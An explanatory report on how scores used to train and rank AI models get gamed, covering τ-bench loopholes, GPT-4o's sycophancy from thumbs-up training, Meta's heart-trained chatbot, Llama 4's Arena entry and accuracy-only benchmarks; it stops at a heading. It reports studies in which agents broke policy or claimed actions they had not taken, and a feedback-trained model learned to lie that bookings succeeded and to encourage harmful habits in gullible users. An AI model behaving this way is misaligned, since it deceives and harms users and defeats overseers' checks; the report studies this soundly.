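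In March 2026 Sierra released another version, and its *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrected answers and tighter criteria for the existing tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026) reports that the release had an AI judge check the conversation as part of scoring retail tasks, though only 40 of those tasks include anything for the judge to check. The airline tasks kept the same two checks. The rule that lets an inactive agent pass some tasks remains, though the share it can pass may have changed because the release also edited some of the tasks.

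*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ-bench treats empty replies and garbled commands as technical faults. It retries them up to three times and, if they persist, leaves the attempt out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline attempts with empty responses and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%. This is like leaving abandoned calls out of a call centre's success rate. An agent that sent one polite sentence and then did nothing would not be excluded, and could still pass the tasks that require no action.

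These faults matter less for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of the English airline tasks when empty replies were counted as failures. Even if 38% of those tasks still require no action, it must have completed about four-fifths of the rest.

### Good endings and bad service

An agent can also leave the database in the correct state by improper means. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts of τ-bench conversations and look for breaches, such as an agent inventing a policy or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the conversations that had passed τ-bench contained at least one breach. GPT-5 was one of the three models tested, so some of the transcripts it judged were its own, but the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand.

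Companies that run real service bots have no answer key, so they often ask another AI model to read the transcript and decide whether the bot did well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared an AI judge with τ²-bench's own scoring on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark had failed.

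To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations. The benchmark agreed with them on whether the agent had handled the request correctly about 82% of the time, and the judge only 58%. They also found 11 cases in which the agent had changed a record against the rules, for example by cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11. A stronger judge passed six. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy to read, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

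So τ²-bench's scoring was still the better guide, despite its loopholes. A pleasant conversation can earn a pass even when the result is wrong, just as a delighted customer may give a high rating after a forbidden cancellation goes through.

### Faster work with AI help

Speed can also improve without any of these problems. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its human support agents an AI assistant. During text chats, it suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The agents received the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting, which helps separate the tool's effect from other changes at the company.

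Agents with the tool resolved about 14% more issues per hour, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also reports. This measure is harder to game than handle time because it combines speed with results:

issues resolved per hour = chats per hour × share of chats resolved

Suppose an agent handles 2.5 chats an hour and resolves 80% of them, for a total of 2 resolved issues an hour. If the agent speeds up to 2.8 chats and resolves 81%, the total rises by 13%. If the agent rushes through 3.2 chats and resolves only 65%, the total still rises, but by just 4%. A higher total therefore does not rule out worse service.

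Chats became roughly a tenth shorter, but agents were probably not cutting people off or giving half-answers. If they had been, the share of issues resolved should have fallen, whereas it rose slightly. Net promoter scores hardly changed, customers expressed more positive feelings in their messages, and fewer agents quit.

The newest and least skilled agents gained the most from the AI tool, and the best gained little. At the Dutch telephone company, by contrast, the bonus had improved ratings only among the more skilled agents. The bonus gave agents a reason to improve but didn't show them how, whereas the AI tool supplied wording and solutions that experienced agents already knew. An experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), fits this explanation. The lowest-performing fifth of service agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time,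 compared with 18% for the top fifth.

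## GPT-4o and training on users' thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly complained that it flattered them. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when they need correction.

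OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more detailed.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

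Suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one. A new rating signal shifts the balance 3 points towards flattery, and some other change shifts it 2 points. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering answer leads by a point and training starts to make flattery more likely. A developer who tested the changes separately would have seen no problem. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so the example only illustrates how this can happen.

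The thumbs-up data is therefore one of several possible causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI concluded the cause was giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. But they also report that the late March version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic. A signal added in April can't explain flattery in March, although OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up data in some form. Retraining the April version without the new signal would show how much it contributed, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in either of its accounts.

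### A successful trial and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests (benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those given the new version liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

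Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said this one felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model prolonged conversations and praised users too much. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because of positive reactions in the trial, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

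The trial was a poor check on this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, users' choices between answers, and how much people used the chatbot. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were better evidence because they did not depend on what users had clicked, but they were hard to weigh against a favourable number.

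The reason the public reacted so differently from the people in the trial is less clear. Flattery may be pleasant at first but irritating after dozens of answers. The loudest critics may also have differed from the average user, who might have kept clicking thumbs-up.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

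### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

OpenAI published no figures on how the rating signal changed GPT-4o, but Meta has published some for its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users could attach to Meta AI's answers. About one answer in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction different weights, while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

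| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model, which Meta had trained on the choices of expert annotators. The 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, and it came with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Still, the training clearly raised the number of hearts, whereas the Dutch telephone company's bonus had not raised average ratings.

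The goodbyes arose because users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes are a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because saying goodbye doesn't make a user satisfied. The behaviour also resembles an agent steering a caller off the phone, although nothing in the score rewarded short conversations.

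The same study shows why companies want to use ratings. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. People who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. Some people may just like chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that better answers kept them. But OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the ratings, like handle time on a planner's spreadsheet, were informative while nobody was trying to raise them.

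### Users who could be swayed

Flattery and extra goodbyes are fairly mild problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for worse ones. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the small model towards answers the simulated users had liked and away from answers the users had disliked.

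In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool themselves, and they tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users talked about harmful habits such as drug use and approved of answers that encouraged those habits, so the assistant learned to give such answers.

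Few real users would behave like this, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with a short description of the user, with hints that the 2% were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose that 20 users out of 1,000 give a thumbs-up only for harmful encouragement, and the other 980 only for sound advice. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns 20. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart earns all 1,000 by giving harmful encouragement to the 20 users who reward it. The average approval rate rises from 98% to 100%, which would look like a small improvement to anyone who saw only that figure.

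Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this assistant and the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of it, though it improved the test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead.

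All of this happened with simulated users whom the researchers had designed to be exploitable. The experiment shows what training can do if such people exist and the model can recognise them. It does not show how common they are. (The targeting did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it, since other differences in the descriptions worked as well.)

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. It rated about one in 1,300 (0.076%) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs. Conversations with the potential to undermine users' judgement got a thumbs-up more often than average. A small group of users thus seems to reward answers that may harm them, though the study did not test whether training on those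 ratings makes the problem worse.

### How much optimisation is too much

Before any of these cases, OpenAI researchers had measured how the quality of answers changes as a developer optimises them harder against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

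They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. True quality followed one of two curves. If the developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest,

true quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

and under reinforcement learning,

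true quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce them. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, true quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. When the developer picks the best of *n* answers, *d*² is roughly log *n* − 1, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises *d* to 3, and true quality falls to 0.75 even though the reward model scores the winning answer higher. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log *d* = α/β − 1.

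The researchers chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the first formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact equation matters less than the overall shape.

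The original study had no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit that the developer sets on the divergence, *d*². Moving further from the starting model helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. More data raises the achievable gain slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the gain by about 41%.

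A developer with real users can see the reward model's score but not the true-quality curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the peak of that curve in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The formulas can predict the peak in a laboratory, but only because the researchers there had a true score to fit them to.

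The curves also cover only part of what may have gone wrong with GPT-4o, because they describe a reward model that imitates its raters imperfectly. In Aouad and colleagues' model, too, raters make random errors but on average prefer the better answer. If people prefer flattery, even a reward model that imitated them perfectly would reward flattery, and collecting more ratings would not help.

### Sycophancy in 2026

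How much people prefer flattery depends on who is asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, still clearly favoured the answer that agreed more. Annotators in the third collection, which drew on five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the answer that agreed less. People who click thumbs-up in a chatbot are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters.

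Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Other work suggests that models become sycophantic before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results weaken the idea that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy in general. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the open models learned from prepared pairs of answers and not from reactions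 collected in a live chatbot.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises SycEval, one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, for varying the timing and strength of the user's objections at once. If a model gives in, the result doesn't show which one caused it. This matters more when reporting a headline rate than when comparing stages of the same model's training.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked at what users would reward today. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to make it more objective or more sycophantic, and also tested it with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the objective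 version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

People did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference. If the result holds, it suggests that ratings may do more to stop a developer from making an assistant candid than to push the assistant toward more and more flattery.

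Companies rarely publish their reward signals, so it is hard to tell how much they still train on such ratings. OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say in either of its accounts that it would stop training on the ratings. Long-term satisfaction may be a better goal, but the company still needs a way to measure it, and an obvious candidate is whether people come back. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o had done well on that measure too. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

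## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Companies can use people's choices between answers to train new models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's thumbs-up, and also to rank finished ones. The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of its Llama 4 model that the public could not download.

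### From votes to a rating

A visitor to the Arena types a question and gets two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor then votes for the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The website chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the voter.

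Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also ranks players in sports and video games. On the Arena's scale, the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.56, or 64%, so the weaker model still wins more than a third of the time. A 10-point lead gives a 51.4% chance, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

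The Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

A vote for "both are bad" counts as a tie, just like a vote that two excellent answers are equally good. The rating therefore measures how much people prefer a model to its rivals, not whether its answers are good enough to rely on.

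### The version Meta entered

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that the larger one, Maverick, offered the best performance for its cost in its class, and cited an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The rating put that version in second place, but it was a different model from the one people could download. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta disclosed in fine print that it had optimised the Arena version for "conversationality".

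Two days after the release, the Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clear that the model had been customised to appeal to human preferences, and promised to update its rules. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The downloadable version of Maverick came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

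Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one was "a chat optimized version", according to *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, so Meta may not have broken a written rule. The launch post was still misleading, because it put one model's rating next to another model's cost. A developer who picked Maverick for its rating would have got a model that voters liked much less.

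Meta did not release the experimental version, so outsiders could not check whether its chatty style had made it less accurate. The downloadable version was respectable but not outstanding. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's generative AI work, denied this. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes the interview, in which LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team and was leaving Meta to start his own company, but his remark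 about using different models fits what the Arena had found. It doesn't support the accusation that Meta trained Llama 4 on the answers.

The episode damaged Meta's credibility. When the company released its next major model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the manipulated results and treated the new results as provisional until independent experts tested them.

### The best of 27

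Before the release, Meta had tested many other versions of its models on the Arena under disguised names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million Arena contests involving 243 models. They also collected contests from the live website between January and March 2025 and identified anonymous models partly by asking who had made them. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for questions about images.

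The Arena let companies see the scores of their private versions and publish only the one they liked best. Even if all 27 versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, each version has a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974²⁷, or about a half, so the best score has about an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 2.0 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally much higher. This is a regressional failure, much like basing a call-centre agent's bonus on the best of 27 weeks.

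The size of that boost depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes on an evenly matched model, chance typically moves its share of wins by about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard deviation is about 6 points. With 1,000 votes, it is about 11. The table shows the average boost from luck alone when a company tests several equally good versions and publishes the best score.

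| Versions tested | Boost in standard deviations | Boost with 1,000 votes each | Boost with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

Versions of one model are often closely related, which can reduce the effect. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They mainly consider benchmarks where every version answers the same questions, so related versions tend to make the same mistakes. On the Arena, each version gets different questions from different voters, so the chance errors in their scores are closer to independent, and the table is probably a fair guide.

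Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The Arena replied publicly that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its best score. The 38-point gap between the other two versions is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than twice the typical error in such a comparison. Voters probably did like one of those versions more than the other.

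### A boost of 11 points or 100

The main dispute was over the size of the boost. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tested many versions. They reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both come from the same assumptions, because testing more versions should raise the best score. The first implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

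The Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, it estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which come from a much cruder calculation.

The two sides were also measuring different things. A spread of 27 or 65 points is too wide to be noise from a few thousand votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between versions. The Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best version. That seems reasonable if the company then releases that version, and if it should be optimizing for voters' preferences. However, Meta released a different version from the one whose rating it published.

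Most of the fall from second to 32nd must have come from how Meta tuned the experimental version, because luck alone can't explain a gap that large. Four models separated Cohere's identical copies, which suggests that a lucky boost of 10 or 20 points might move a model past a handful of rivals.

The Arena also says that the boost from luck fades as new votes arrive. If a version's rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the next 9,000 votes are unbiased, the error shrinks to about 3 points. But the publicity comes on launch day, when the rating is least reliable.

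Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The Arena's preliminary plans included neither. It said it would mark retired models clearly and state explicitly that any company may test several versions. If a company tested more than 10 versions at once, the Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Meta's 27 versions would have triggered the label, but a company that tested exactly 10 would have avoided it while still getting about three-quarters of the boost.

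Small differences in rank mean little even without private testing. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that only three of the gaps were statistically convincing, before any correction for hidden versions.

### Training on the Arena's questions

Each contest also gives a company data. A company that runs its own model can record every question the Arena sends it, while one whose model runs on another firm's computers may have to ask for a share. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. This is partly because on some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the start-up Reka's highest figure was 3.3%.

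The Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8% as the paper implied. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two categories come to 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to see how much Arena data might help. They replaced none, 30% or 70% of the usual training examples with examples from the Arena. An AI judge, GPT-4o, then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test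 of general knowledge, barely changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

Under the rating formula, raising the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points, far more than any company could gain by luck. The Arena pointed out that the experiment used no human voters. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the Arena's ranking (98.6%), which suggests that the judge's preferences resemble the voters'. But most of the models used to measure that correlation had not been trained on Arena data, and the correlation may be weaker for models that have.

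Whether such training is gaming is also debatable. If people ask an assistant certain kinds of question, training it on those questions may make it more useful to them. MMLU scores can't settle this, because training could make a model's answers much more helpful without adding to its factual knowledge. Better evidence would come from people who don't use the Arena.

The Arena's questions are an unrepresentative sample of what people want from AI. Many of its users are software developers who like puzzles and mathematics, and one set of 33,000 questions included dozens about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. The Arena appeals to visitors partly because they can ask anything, but some questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with last month's questions therefore already has a small share of next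 month's.

The mix of questions also changes, which makes old ratings less comparable. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. If the Arena retires a model that is good at Russian before many Russian speakers arrive, the model's rating will stay too low. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the rest.

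### Long answers, lists and emoticons

Voters judge answers by what they can easily see, such as length, headings, bold type and a friendly tone. Two answers may look equally confident, and checking the facts takes effort that voters aren't paid for. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It gives examples of voters choosing an impressive-looking answer over an accurate one.

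Surge has a commercial reason to criticise free public voting, and its figure doesn't show that half the votes were mistakes. If every contest had a clear winner, voters who disagreed with Surge about half the time would be doing no better than tossing a coin. But many contests are between two answers of similar quality, and careful judges would disagree about those too.

In August 2024 the Arena introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

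log-odds that A wins = quality gap + *c* × length difference + similar terms for headings, lists and bold type

The model estimates *c*, the other weights and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points, but A's answers are usually much longer. If the model estimates that A would win only 52% of the time with answers of equal length, the adjusted lead is 14 points.

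Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. After the adjustment, small models that wrote long, well-formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford University, had a similar problem with an AI judge. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The same model scored 23% when told to be brief and 64% when told to go into detail. A length-controlled version, introduced in 2024, uses a statistical model to predict how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. With this correction, the same instructions moved the score only from 42% to 52%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's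 ranking and the Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, evidently because the AI judge had favoured long answers even more than human voters did.

Neither correction distinguishes padding from useful detail. If a longer answer wins because it explains something the shorter one left out, the adjustment may take away credit the model deserved. The adjustment also covers only the features its designers thought to count. With style control, Meta's experimental Maverick dropped from second to fifth, still far above the released model's 32nd place in the ordinary ranking. Much of the experimental model's appeal probably came from features the adjustment did not measure, such as its enthusiasm and emoticons.

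### A $3.1 billion company

Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. The Arena kept growing despite the criticism. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May, a month after the Llama 4 episode. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By October its valuation had reached $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

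The Arena's income comes from evaluations it has sold to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025. By June 2026 these were bringing in $100 million a year. Every major AI laboratory uses the Arena, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Companies in the ranking can therefore also be its customers. This gives the Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't show that money affects anyone's rank. It also makes openness about private tests more important than it was when the Arena was a university project.

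The Arena has strengths as a measure of what people like. Voters ask their own questions and don't know which company's model they are voting for. By June 2026 the Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes from 700 million conversations. A large lead is good evidence that the Arena's visitors prefer a model's answers, provided the ranked model is the one released to the public.

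The Arena ranking is stronger evidence of which answers people prefer than of which are true, and the Arena has started to measure other qualities. In March 2026 it published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to questions based on nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. The Arena has also added measures of factual accuracy and of how well models carry out longer tasks such as coding and document analysis.

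## Benchmarks that count only correct answers

A benchmark with an answer key doesn't depend on voters' tastes, so it gives no credit for length or emoticons. Most benchmarks give a point for each correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rule is one reason AI models keep making things up. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

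### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it will get 60 right and none wrong. A ranking that counts only correct answers scores the model about ten points higher for guessing, although the wrong answers would mislead its users.

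Even a wild guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. This is a form of the multitask problem, because holding back when unsure is part of the job but the score doesn't reward it. Guessing neglects that part of the job more than it games the score, since the rules allow guesses and some are right.

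A penalty for wrong answers can change this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average and declining earns zero. Answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). To make guessing pointless below a chosen confidence threshold *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for *k*:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

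The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the cautious model still scores 60.

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise a model has no basis for deciding when it is sure enough to answer, and the ranking will depend on an undisclosed penalty. They argue that existing benchmarks should also adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

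### Two models with almost the same accuracy

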